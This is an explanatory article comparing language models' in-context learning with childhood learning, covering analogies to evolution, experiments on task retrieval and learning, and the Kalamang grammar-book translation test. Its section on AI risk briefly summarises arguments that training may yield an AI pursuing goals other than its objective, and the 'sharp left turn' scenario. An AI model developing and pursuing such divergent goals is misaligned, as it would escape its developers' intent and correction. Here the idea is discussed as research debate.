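# Learning new skills inside a context window compared with learning in childhood

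## What is being compared, and why

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a new task from the text it is reading, without any change to the model itself. For example, a user can define an unfamiliar word for a chatbot, which then uses it correctly for the rest of the conversation. A child who hears a new word from a parent and tries it out at dinner seems to do much the same thing. Researchers have found the resemblance close enough to borrow tests from the study of child language. They disagree about which part of a human life in-context learning corresponds to, and some arguments about the risks of AI depend on the answer.

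### Weights, tokens and the context window

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. It reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Training starts from random weights. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually add shorter rounds of training afterwards, on worked examples or on trial and error with rewards, which change the weights again. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, however many people talk to the model.

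The content of the context window differs from one conversation to the next. The window holds the text that a model can take into account at one time, such as instructions, documents and the exchange so far. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made in-context learning widely known, had 175 billion weights and a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Windows now reach a million tokens. When a conversation ends, the model loses the context, along with anything it learned there that no one has saved.

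Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described GPT-3's learning as two nested loops. The outer loop is pretraining, which builds a broad set of skills into the weights. The inner loop is in-context learning, in which the model uses those skills to adapt to the context. One of their demonstrations came from developmental linguistics. They defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania and gave an example sentence using the word. Then they gave GPT-3 only a definition of "Gigamuru", a type of Japanese musical instrument, and the model wrote a sentence whose speaker loved to play one at home. For "screeg", to swing a sword at something, it wrote a slightly awkward sentence with the past tense misspelled as "screeghed".

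GPT-3's weights did not change during any of this. The demonstration used only a handful of words in one sitting, so it illustrates the ability but hardly measures it. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning something from scratch or recognising a pattern from its training, and they meant their terms to cover both.

### Evolution or a lifetime

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman argues that gradient descent corresponds to evolution and in-context learning corresponds to human learning. He starts from the differences between training a network and human learning. Pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than a comparably fluent person ever sees. A person can learn a skill from an explanation or a few examples, while training the same skill into the weights takes a large dataset. Training on one skill can also ruin another, which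 rarely happens to people. And people have no separate training phase after which learning stops. Many AI researchers take these differences as evidence that the technology is deficient, but Buckman thinks they are comparing the wrong things.

Most of the mismatches then disappear. Evolution was slow and used experience very inefficiently, and it compressed the results into DNA, much as pretraining compresses human writing into weights. Over a lifetime, a person learns with one brain and modest energy, taking in experience as it comes, as a model takes in its context. Buckman adds a mathematical link between evolution and gradient descent. Both proceed by small local improvements, and under certain assumptions the expected change in an inherited trait follows the gradient of fitness.

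He concedes in a footnote that language models have more weights than the human genome has room for, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more advanced than a newborn. This seems a bigger problem than a footnote suggests. Pretraining supplies things that people get from evolution, such as a readiness to learn, but also things they get from school, such as French and organic chemistry.

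There is also some evidence against excusing the need for so much data in this way. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained small models from scratch on two collections of text, each about the size of a year of a child's linguistic input. As part of the training, the models saw several sentences with the same word masked and had to produce another sentence that used it. When they were later given four new words and a sentence that fitted one of them, they chose correctly 72% and 77% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama-3 8B, a Meta model trained on vastly more text, scored 71% and 78%. So models can learn to pick up words from context without an evolution's worth of data, at least when they are trained specifically to do so.

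The rival comparison treats training itself as the equivalent of a human lifetime. Quintin Pope argued for it in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth. He was disputing an argument about values from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on copies of their genes, but humans do not pursue that goal, so training an AI hard on an exact objective may also produce a system with a different goal.

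Pope answers that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by shaping genes. The genes specified a learning process and a set of rewards, which produced each person's values through experience. Gradient descent changes a network's processing directly, as experience changes a brain. He adds that evolution produced humans once, whereas billions of people have each formed values under slightly different conditions, and anyone can study them. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have favoured those who cared about it. He roughly estimated that 60% of the evidence about how an AI's values relate to its training should come from human learning and 4% from evolution. He later moved much of that weight to results from machine learning.

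Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, lays out a similar correspondence. The genome matches the training code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning matches the training run, and the way an adult thinks matches the trained system. The engineers take evolution's place. In-context learning then matches something much smaller, like what an adult can pick up in an afternoon and hold in mind. Byrnes doubts that it amounts even to that. When a person works on a hard problem, what they learn in the first half changes how they think in the second, and without this constant updating they would be like an amnesiac. He did not think GPT-3 updated itself this way. A context window nearly five hundred times as long as GPT-3's may make up some of the difference, but how much would have to be measured.

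Others put the boundary elsewhere. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic placed pretraining between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. He reasoned that a network starts as random numbers while a brain starts with a good deal of structure, so pretraining has to supply some of what evolution gives the brain as well as what a child learns. *Nested Learning* (2025) goes further and treats pretraining as a case of in-context learning whose context is the entire training set. On that view, pretraining and in-context learning differ in how often they update and in whether what they learn passes into more lasting storage.

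Buckman and Pope contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they ask different questions and an analogy can be good for one and poor for the other. Buckman asks why training is so slow and expensive, and Pope asks where values come from.

### What each matching implies for AI risk

If training resembles evolution, Yudkowsky's worry has a precedent, because evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and it failed to pass on its own objective. Some writers also use the analogy to raise a concern about speed. Human abilities grew enormously in a very short part of evolutionary time, and these writers expect a trained system's abilities to outpace its training in a similar way, a scenario they call the "sharp left turn".

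Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the explosion in human capabilities to humans passing on what they learned. In most animals, each generation performs billions of steps of learning that are lost when it dies. Once humans could pass on a useful part of that learning, progress compounded. Current AI training has no comparable loss between generations to recover from. *A lens on the sharp left turn optimization slack* describes Pope's view of training as more like a single continuous lifetime. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also finds evolution a poor analogy, although he and Pope disagree about whether an AI could go on learning without limit.

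Pope's reply is about training, and it seems weaker when applied to deployment. If Buckman is right that a conversation is a small lifetime, then a deployed model loses what it learned at the end of each one, just as Pope's animals do, and any software that carries notes between conversations plays the part of culture.

If training corresponds to a human lifetime, an AI's values are more predictable, though hardly safe. People's values usually depend heavily on what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up fond of dogs is unlikely to want a world without them, even after gaining great power. Pope does not claim that people simply pursue reward, since most would refuse to press a button that gave them maximal pleasure but killed a member of their family. For AI, this suggests paying more attention to what training rewards than to the context window, where a system mostly acts on values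 it already has.

### A test in small networks

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, tested the evolutionary analogy experimentally. Biologists distinguish traits fixed by genes from plasticity, in which the same genes produce different traits depending on cues. The water flea *Daphnia*, for example, grows a protective helmet and spines only when it detects chemicals from predators. In theory, natural selection favors fixed traits in stable environments and plasticity in environments that change but provide reliable cues. Ku and colleagues asked whether transformers, the type of network behind current language models, follow the same pattern, with weights in the role of genes and in-context learning in the role of plasticity.

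They trained four-layer networks on two tasks. In one, the network saw ten points from a wave and had to predict the wave's height at another point. They varied the stability of the environment by adjusting how much the wave changed between training batches, and the reliability of the cues by adjusting the noise in the ten points. The other task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each character had a label, 0 or 1, which could flip between batches. The network saw two characters with labels, which were sometimes wrong, and then had to label a new drawing of one of them.

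To find out which kind of learning a network relied on, they gave it a new wave or a new labelling with clean examples and measured two errors. E_context is the distance between the network's answer and the answer implied by the examples. E_weights is the distance from the answer that would have been right in the training environment at that moment. The score is

E_weights / (E_context + E_weights)

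so a network that follows its context scores near 1 and a network that follows its weights scores near 0.

The results largely fit the biology. On the wave task, the score fell as the environment grew more stable, and fell steeply as change stopped altogether. Cleaner cues raised it, mostly when stability was low or moderate. On the characters, the reliability of the cues mattered most until the labels were almost permanent, and then the networks switched to their weights. With perfectly reliable cues, however, networks could go on using the context even when nothing ever changed. Ku and colleagues suspected that the difficulty of learning each solution explained this, and tested the idea by making memorisation easier. In a stable environment with all 1,623 characters, networks typically began by using the context and drifted towards their weights, but with only 100 characters the order reversed.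 In the version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Ku and colleagues describe the outcome as a tension between the strategy that best suits the environment and the one that is easiest to learn.

These are toy problems, and on the character task "learning in context" amounts to copying the label from the matching picture. The researchers claim only a similarity in function, not a shared mechanism. The experiment doesn't decide between Buckman and Pope, because a single human memory shows a similar division. People know their native grammar for life but remember where they parked only until they drive home. The experiment does explain why one network would have both kinds of learning, and which kind of material is likely to be learned in each way.

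### When a skill counts as new

Because the broad analogies are so unsettled, it is more useful to compare the parts of learning separately. A child can tell a new game from a familiar one, follow an explanation, copy an example, experiment, turn the day's fragile memories into lasting knowledge, and build on that knowledge years later. The question is which of these abilities have a counterpart in the context window.

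Answering it requires some way to tell that a model has learned a thing and did not already have it. In what follows, a skill counts as genuinely new if it passes three tests:

1. The material was absent from the model's training.
2. Without the context, the model performs near the floor, meaning the score that guessing would give.
3. With the context, the skill transfers to cases that the context did not contain.

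The hardest thing to establish is that a skill was absent from training. Brown and colleagues tried to remove their test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in. They flagged every question that shared a run of about thirteen words with the training text. This caught more than half the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, although scores on the unflagged questions were usually close to scores on the full set. Researchers like invented words partly because they avoid much of this problem.

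The starting point still needs checking, because the sound of a made-up word can hint at a meaning. *Machine-assisted quantitizing designs* (2023) describes such a check on GPT-4, now an old model. When asked what "zoorplick" meant, GPT-4 offered no meaning. Given three or four sentences in which the word stood for glue or for a thief, it worked out the meaning in English, Turkish and Estonian. It needed more sentences when the word stood for a bear, because a single sentence about a bear often fits other wild predators too. Wang and colleagues also tested transfer, using words that had never appeared in the training drill and a new sentence to be matched each time.

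A model can pass all three tests without learning a new skill if the only new thing is a name. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers taught models the invented word "~foo" through ten examples in the prompt. In one version, the word meant answering in a single sentence, and scores for doing so rose by 71% to 90% across three Google models. All three models could surely write a single sentence beforehand, so they had learned a label for something they could already do. The same is true of GPT-4 and glue. The tests therefore have to apply to the skill the word refers to.

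A skill can count as new without being new in every respect. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that in-context learning only works on tasks at least somewhat related to those in pretraining, because a learning method that suits some problems must suit others badly. Similarly, a six-year-old learning a new card game already knows about taking turns and winning, but the child is still learning a new skill as long as the rules are new.

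## Recognising a known task or learning a new one

A six-year-old who joins a card game may already know it under another name, or may have to learn the rules by watching. An onlooker could easily confuse the two, because in both cases the child watches a few rounds and then plays correctly. It is also hard to tell whether a language model is using its context to identify a task it learned in pretraining (task retrieval) or to learn a mapping or rule that pretraining did not supply (task learning). Early evidence favoured retrieval. Later experiments found task learning too, although some of it looks less like learning on closer inspection.

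### In-context learning as a guess about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put the retrieval view into mathematical form. In one of their examples, a prompt gives Albert Einstein's nationality as German and Mahatma Gandhi's as Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 rates "Polish" the most probable next word. On their account, this ability comes from learning to predict ordinary documents. A document usually keeps to one kind of content, such as short biographies, and a model that infers the kind early will predict the rest better. Given a list of examples, the model uses the same process to infer what they share, which here is that each pairs a name with a nationality.

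The model's prediction is then an average over all the tasks it might be facing:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over the possible tasks. (Xie and colleagues use an integral, which also covers tasks that vary continuously.) The first factor is the probability of the answer given a task, and the second is the probability of that task given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the second factor is proportional to the task's prior (its probability before any examples) multiplied by the probability of the examples under that task.

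Suppose there are only two candidate tasks. In the known task, favourable film reviews are labelled "positive" and unfavourable ones "negative". In the new task, the labels are reversed. The known task has a prior probability of 0.999 and the new one 0.001. In either task one label in ten is wrong, so each reversed label in the prompt is nine times as likely under the new task. The odds on the new task start at 1 to 999 and grow ninefold with each reversed label. Its probability is about 7.5% after two examples, 42% after three and 87% after four. The model's answers would therefore switch quite suddenly, even though each example provided the same amount of evidence.

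In this picture, the model doesn't learn a new skill. It could do both tasks from the start, and the examples only changed which one it did. A task the model doesn't already know has a prior probability of zero. Examples update that probability by multiplying it, so it stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains, and the model can only choose among tasks it already knows.

Xie and colleagues proved that a model of this kind identifies the right task when given enough examples. The main difficulty was that prompts join examples in ways that ordinary text does not. After the word "German", a biography normally continues with an occupation, but a prompt may move on to Mahatma Gandhi. The proof holds when the information inside each example outweighs the confusion caused by these transitions, so longer examples help. It also assumes that the pretraining data includes the prompt's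 task.

They then ran an experiment without that assumption. They generated 1,000 documents in an artificial language from five random processes, which they called concepts, and trained small networks on the documents. The networks became more accurate with more examples when the prompts came from the same concepts, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five other concepts, as a prior of zero would predict. Five concepts is very few, and later work showed that the number matters a great deal.

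Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different proof. They argue that when pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it. Both proofs assume that the task is already in the mixture. They show how retrieval could work, but they can't rule out that real models also do something else.

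### Random, reversed and meaningless labels

Early experiments on real language models seemed to confirm the retrieval view. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. The prompts normally contained 16 examples with correct answers. When the researchers replaced those answers with random ones, performance usually fell by no more than five percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Some models kept more than 90% of the benefit of having examples even when every example had a wrong answer.

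Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example questions with random sentences from elsewhere lowered the scores of most models by 3 to 16 points. Showing the range of possible answers helped, as did the format of a question followed by an answer. The largest exception to the main finding was one model's loss of nearly 14 points on financial news. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not seem to learn new tasks if learning means capturing how inputs correspond to labels, but that they did if it also includes adapting to the kind of text and the format.

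The experiment shows that the models did not need correct labels for these tasks, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could have used them. Someone who can already add will keep adding correctly after seeing a worksheet full of wrong sums, which doesn't show that they can't learn from worksheets. A better test gives the model labels that contain information it lacks.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, did this by reversing the labels, as in the worked example above. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples would score below 50% on questions with two possible answers. Small models hardly changed their answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with all labels reversed, so more than three quarters of its answers followed the prompt rather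 than what it had learned in training. The original GPT-3 models fell to about the level of guessing but not clearly below it.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which give no hint of the task. Accuracy fell a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored near chance in its versions with 8 billion and 62 billion weights, but well above chance in the version with 540 billion.

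The final stage of a model's training also matters. After training to follow instructions, PaLM got better at using arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed labels. Its accuracy against the original labels never fell below the level of guessing, whereas the untuned version's had fallen as low as 31%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels, although none of that training included them. A model's failure to follow its context may therefore reflect a trained preference for the usual meaning of words rather than an inability to learn. Small models still have trouble. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their answers matched reversed labels on film reviews only about 52% of the time, which is roughly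 chance.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured task recognition and task learning separately. They tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets, using three kinds of prompt. The first had correct labels, so a model could use both abilities. The second had random labels, so a model could only recognise the task. The third used numbers, letters or symbols as labels and left out any wording that revealed the task. They reassigned these labels at random for every prompt, because models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

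With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and examples were added. Even a model with 350 million weights did about ten points better than guessing after eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones improved steeply. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary symbols as with normal labels. The same model could not follow reversed labels in Wei and colleagues' experiment, but the two findings are compatible because an arbitrary symbol has no established meaning for the model to overcome.

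Sixteen or 32 examples is also not many. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used the longer windows of later models to supply hundreds or thousands of examples, and found that this could override biases from pretraining. The Bayesian formula predicts this for any task with a prior above zero, because a lower prior only means that the model needs more examples before it switches to that task.

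But in all of these experiments, as with "~foo", the models may have learned only a new label. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern back to concepts from pretraining. Wei and colleagues have some evidence that avoids this objection. Their largest models could also sort lists of numbers into two classes according to a hidden linear rule, a task in which knowing about film reviews doesn't help.

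### How many tasks it takes to learn a method

Small networks trained from scratch make a cleaner test, because the researcher knows every task in the training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An example consisted of another list of eight numbers, x, and an answer y, calculated by multiplying the two lists item by item, adding up the results and including a little random noise:

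y = w · x + noise

The network received up to 16 examples from one task and had to predict the answer for each new x. Every pretraining task came from a fixed collection, and the researchers varied its size. They then tested the networks on values of w outside the collection.

Two ideal strategies served as yardsticks. A perfect memoriser keeps every w from training and averages them, giving each a weight proportional to

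exp(−(sum of squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the Bayesian formula again, with a prior of zero on everything outside the collection. The other strategy, ridge regression, ignores the collection and calculates w directly from the examples:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X is a table of the example inputs, y is the list of their answers and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is the best strategy when w can be any list of numbers drawn from a bell curve.

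With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose, they behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more training on each collection of tasks, which ought to favour memorising. It did so up to 16,384 tasks, but somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 the effect reversed, and more training brought the networks closer to ridge regression. Above this threshold they solved new tasks about as well as possible, including tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memoriser fails.

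The threshold is also surprisingly low. Doubling the length of the hidden list only about doubled the number of training tasks needed, even though the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the list's length. The networks therefore can't have been relying on stored solutions to cover all the possible tasks.

This is good evidence against the view that in-context learning can only pick from tasks seen in training. But Raventós and colleagues' phrase "fundamentally new tasks" overstates the result, because each new task had new numbers but the same form as every training task. The networks had learned a method and applied it to new data, much as a child who knows long division can divide numbers they have never seen before. Most of that child's learning happened earlier, in the lessons on division.

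Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain why a network would learn the method at all, given that memorising predicts the training data better. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task and on guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. In each case, they found, a network's predictions were a weighted blend of those from a memoriser and those from a generaliser, which allows for any task of the right form. The log of the odds in favour of memorising was

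η = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

N is the amount of training and D is the number of training tasks. ΔL is how much better the memoriser predicts the training data, and the last term penalises the memoriser for being more complex. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour.

Early in training N is small, so the penalty dominates and the network uses the simpler general method. With more training, the memoriser's better predictions count for more, and the network may switch to it. A larger collection of tasks is more complex to store, which delays the switch. With only three fitted constants, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions, and it did similarly well on the other two tasks. Ku and colleagues saw a similar drift from relying on context to relying on weights with handwritten characters.

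Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with a large number of tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported movement only towards the general method. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the threshold depends partly on how long the researchers trained their networks. In their formula, though, the time until a network reverts to memorising can grow without limit once there are so many tasks that both strategies give nearly the same answers.

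The early general phase does not seem specific to transformers. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) found it in a much simpler learner trained on 16 regression tasks. It first predicted the average task, then approximated a general solution, and finally memorised the 16 training tasks. Wang, Tang and colleagues also found, in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024), that recognising tasks and learning them compete during the pretraining of language models. Models did worse at in-context learning when this competition was stronger.

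It is less clear how far the results on small networks apply to large ones. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, wider networks memorised more, while in Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger language models were better at task learning. The difference may be because pretraining text contains far more tasks than even a large model can store. This is hard to check because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web pages. Raventós and colleagues leave the question open, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, still lists how far a new task can differ from those in pretraining as a subject of current research.

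These experiments also show that calling a network Bayesian is different from saying that it retrieves a known task. Raventós and colleagues call their networks non-Bayesian because they depart from the best strategy for the collection of training tasks. But ridge regression is also Bayesian if the prior covers every possible w. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore say that whether the networks are Bayesian depends on the assumptions. A Bayesian account describes retrieval only when the prior is limited to tasks that appeared in training.

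A more direct objection to treating language models as Bayesian comes from a study cited in *AutoElicit* (2024), in which the models violated the martingale property that Bayesian learning requires. Roughly, this property means that a Bayesian's forecast should not change on average when the forecaster imagines further data drawn from that same forecast. If models fail this test, the Bayesian formula at best approximates what they do.

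### New structure in larger models

Another approach is to look inside a language model as it processes text. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings usually have similar lists. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid that the model was not shown. They gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares. The model had to predict a word that could come next.

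The model's representations reflected the ordinary meanings of the words when it had little context, but with enough context they changed until a two-dimensional plot of them looked like the grid. Accuracy rose sharply soon afterwards. Copying pairs of neighbours from earlier in the sequence could not account for the improvement. Since the arrangement was random, the model can't have learned it beforehand, although it may well have encountered grids in general. Park and colleagues note that studies of people, using pictures instead of words, have found very similar results.

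Prior knowledge persisted, however. When the researchers arranged the days of the week around a circle in scrambled order, the model's representations contained both orders, but the usual one dominated. Given enough context, the model still followed the scrambled order in its answers.

A rearranged representation is of little use if the model can't do anything else with it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether four open models could use such representations, with grids and lines of words. The models could continue a sequence directly, but they struggled when the sequence was in a user's message and they had to answer in a new message, even though their representations of the grid were just as accurate.

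Lepori and colleagues then added a second task. They followed the sequence with a few pairs of words related by a rule, such as moving two squares down the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. The open models reached only about 40% on the smaller grid and did poorly elsewhere. When the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, some of these models scored above 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations "inert", meaning the information is there but the model does not use it.

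They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering. These models did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models made almost no mistakes when they were given the coordinates. Both families now have much stronger successors, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between encoding a structure and being able to use it should still apply. It matches the transfer test for a new skill. Models also had difficulty with more realistic material at about the same time. On Tencent's *CL-bench* (2026), which tests learning new knowledge from a supplied text, GPT-5.1 came first among ten models with 23.7%.

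### Known parts in a new arrangement

During in-context learning, a model answers from the examples it reads and what it knew before, without storing the examples. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) argues that this still satisfies a standard mathematical definition of learning, which requires only that a learner become probably and approximately correct given enough examples. To measure how well models learn this way, De Wynter tested four of them on nine families of formal tasks with up to 100 examples. Accuracy rose steadily with more examples.

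This definition is too broad to settle the dispute, because a model that ends up giving the right answers satisfies it whether the model found the task in a large store or worked it out afresh. Wies and colleagues used the same definition and proved that retrieval satisfies it.

A model can also combine retrieval and learning, because a task can be new as a whole even when all its parts are familiar. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned general operations, such as copying and reordering, could go beyond its training tasks by applying them to content it has never seen them combined with. On the Bayesian account, this gives a positive prior to many tasks that no training document contained. In such cases the model retrieves the operations and learns the combination. Niu and colleagues (2025) similarly find, in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, that in-context learning goes beyond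 memorising the training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm.

Human learning also combines prior knowledge with new learning. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The Dynamic Interplay Between In-Context and In-Weight Learning*, give the example of an expert violinist who picks up a mandolin for the first time. The musician spent thousands of hours learning the violin, but may quickly work out how each mandolin string is tuned. In a footnote, they grant that some people would call in-context learning inference instead, and add that the same question arises when people learn from a few examples. If having strong prior knowledge meant that a model wasn't learning, the violinist wouldn't be learning either.

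*From Copying to Composition* (2026) tests whether a model combines known parts or just copies an example. Each prompt uses made-up word endings for four meanings, such as "big" and "many". It shows three of the four possible combinations, and the model must apply the missing one to a new word. In one prompt, "big" adds "or" and "many" adds "nak", so the right answer for several big wugs is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the most similar example, which describes one big thing, answers "wug-or-um" instead, so this mistake shows that the model is copying.

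The word "wug" comes from a 1958 study in which the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an imaginary creature called a wug and asked what two of them were. Even most of the preschoolers said "wugs", applying an English rule they already had to a word they had never heard. The test for models requires more, since the endings are new as well, but it still relies on knowing that words can take endings and that endings can be combined.

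The best way to distinguish retrieval from learning would be to measure how error changes as examples accumulate, on tasks increasingly unlike those in training. A model that can only retrieve will improve until it finds the closest task from its training. Its error will then level off, and its mistakes will be correct answers to that task. If a model can combine known parts, its error will level off only when a task needs a part it lacks. If it can learn in the full sense, its error will keep falling until only the noise in the examples is left. Raventós and colleagues came close to this experiment when they tested points between known tasks, but all of their tasks had the same form.

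It is hard to find material far enough from a large language model's training to test whether the model is learning something new. The material has to be invented or extremely rare, such as Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the internet. Psychologists have the same difficulty with children, since no one has a complete record of what a six-year-old has heard.

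## Translating an unseen language from a grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands, off West Papua in Indonesia. Language models have had little chance to learn it in pretraining, but the linguist Eline Visser has written a 573-page grammar of it and compiled a dictionary. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer, Visser and colleagues turned this material into a test called Machine Translation from One Book. A model gets the book in its context window and must translate sentences between Kalamang and English. Google, Meta and the Chinese company MiniMax have since reported scores on the test to show what their models could do with long contexts.

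### Google's comparison with a human learner

The test supplies the grammar book, a Kalamang-English word list, and 375 Kalamang sentences paired with English translations. The whole book was too long for many models, so Tanzer and colleagues also prepared shorter versions, which *Cartridges* (2025) describes. One version is about 50,000 tokens long and contains an overview chapter, a table of word parts, and the word list. Another is about 100,000 tokens long and contains the chapters they considered most important for translation.

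In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the entire book. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quoted Google's claim, from its technical report, that the model learned to translate English into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". Computer Weekly's *Google claims AI advances with Gemini LLM* reported human ratings of 4.36 out of 6 for Gemini and 5.52 for a human learner. The person was clearly better in those ratings, but they are for translating Kalamang into English, while Google's claim of a similar level is about translating English into Kalamang.

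Slator also quoted a sceptic who asked whether any of the 200 or so people able to judge the translations had done so, and apparently none had. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out that Google's judge was the human learner, who was not fluent in Kalamang and who rated their own translations along with the model's. A beginner can check an English translation against the correct one fairly well. A Kalamang translation is harder to judge, because there may be several good ways to say the same thing and a beginner knows few of them. The ratings were therefore less reliable for translation into Kalamang, the direction in which Google claimed parity.

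### Separating the examples from the explanations

A grammar book contains explanations, such as that the ending *-at* marks the object of a verb, and example sentences with translations, such as *bal se sorat koraru*, "The dog has bitten the fish". The original test gave models both, so a good score could have come from either. Aycock and colleagues separated the two to find out which mattered.

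The researchers used the book's formatting to extract every example sentence and every word or phrase that came with a translation, about 18,000 words in total. The remaining 81,000 or so were explanation. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper relative of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book, only the examples, only the explanations, or none of it. The original test had 50 sentences for each direction, which they combined into one set of 100 and used for both directions.

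They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a correct one. It compares runs of up to six characters, single words and pairs of neighbouring words. If P is the share of the translation's pieces that also occur in the correct version, and R is the share of the correct version's pieces that occur in the translation, the score is

100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

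This score weights recall (R) more heavily than precision (P). A score of 34 means, very roughly, that a third of the correct version appeared in the translation. The original test used an older measure, chrF, which compares only characters and so is less sensitive to word order.

| What Gemini 1.5 Flash had in its prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| No book | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
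| Parallel sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |

For translation into English, the examples alone worked as well as the whole book, with less than a fifth of the text. One test sentence, *Ma kaleuna ning*, means "He has a kidney-disease". Gemini translated it as "He is sick" with only the examples, "He/She is not sick" with the whole book, and "He/She is not going" with only the explanations. The "He/She" seems to come from a convention of grammar books.

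When translating into Kalamang, the model scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues suggest that the gain came from extra vocabulary rather than from the model learning from the explanations, since the explanations also contain Kalamang words. The examples contained 41% of the different Kalamang words in the correct translations, and the whole book contained 46%.

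To test this idea they took all 17 set-ups they had tried and fitted a straight line that predicts the score from vocabulary coverage:

score = a + b × (share of the needed words that appear in the prompt)

Coverage alone accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% for translation into English. Prompt length did not predict the score. Prompts that included the explanations did not beat the scores their coverage predicted by more than chance would explain, as they should have if the explanations had taught the model how Kalamang sentences work.

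The regression has only seventeen points, and its slope depends a good deal on the three set-ups that supplied none of the needed words. It therefore can't rule out a small benefit from explanations, though it makes a large one unlikely. The model may also have learned more than vocabulary, because a parallel sentence shows where the verb goes and which ending the object takes, and a model could pick these up without any explanation.

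The choice of examples mattered more than their number. When Aycock and colleagues looked up five examples for each word in the sentence to be translated, the prompt averaged only about 850 words, yet Gemini scored 38.9 translating into Kalamang, better than with the whole book. Adding the word list and 400 more parallel sentences to the book's examples gave scores of 40.7 into Kalamang and 46.6 into English. Adding them to the whole book made the prompt nearly four times as long and gave 43.7 and 46.1.

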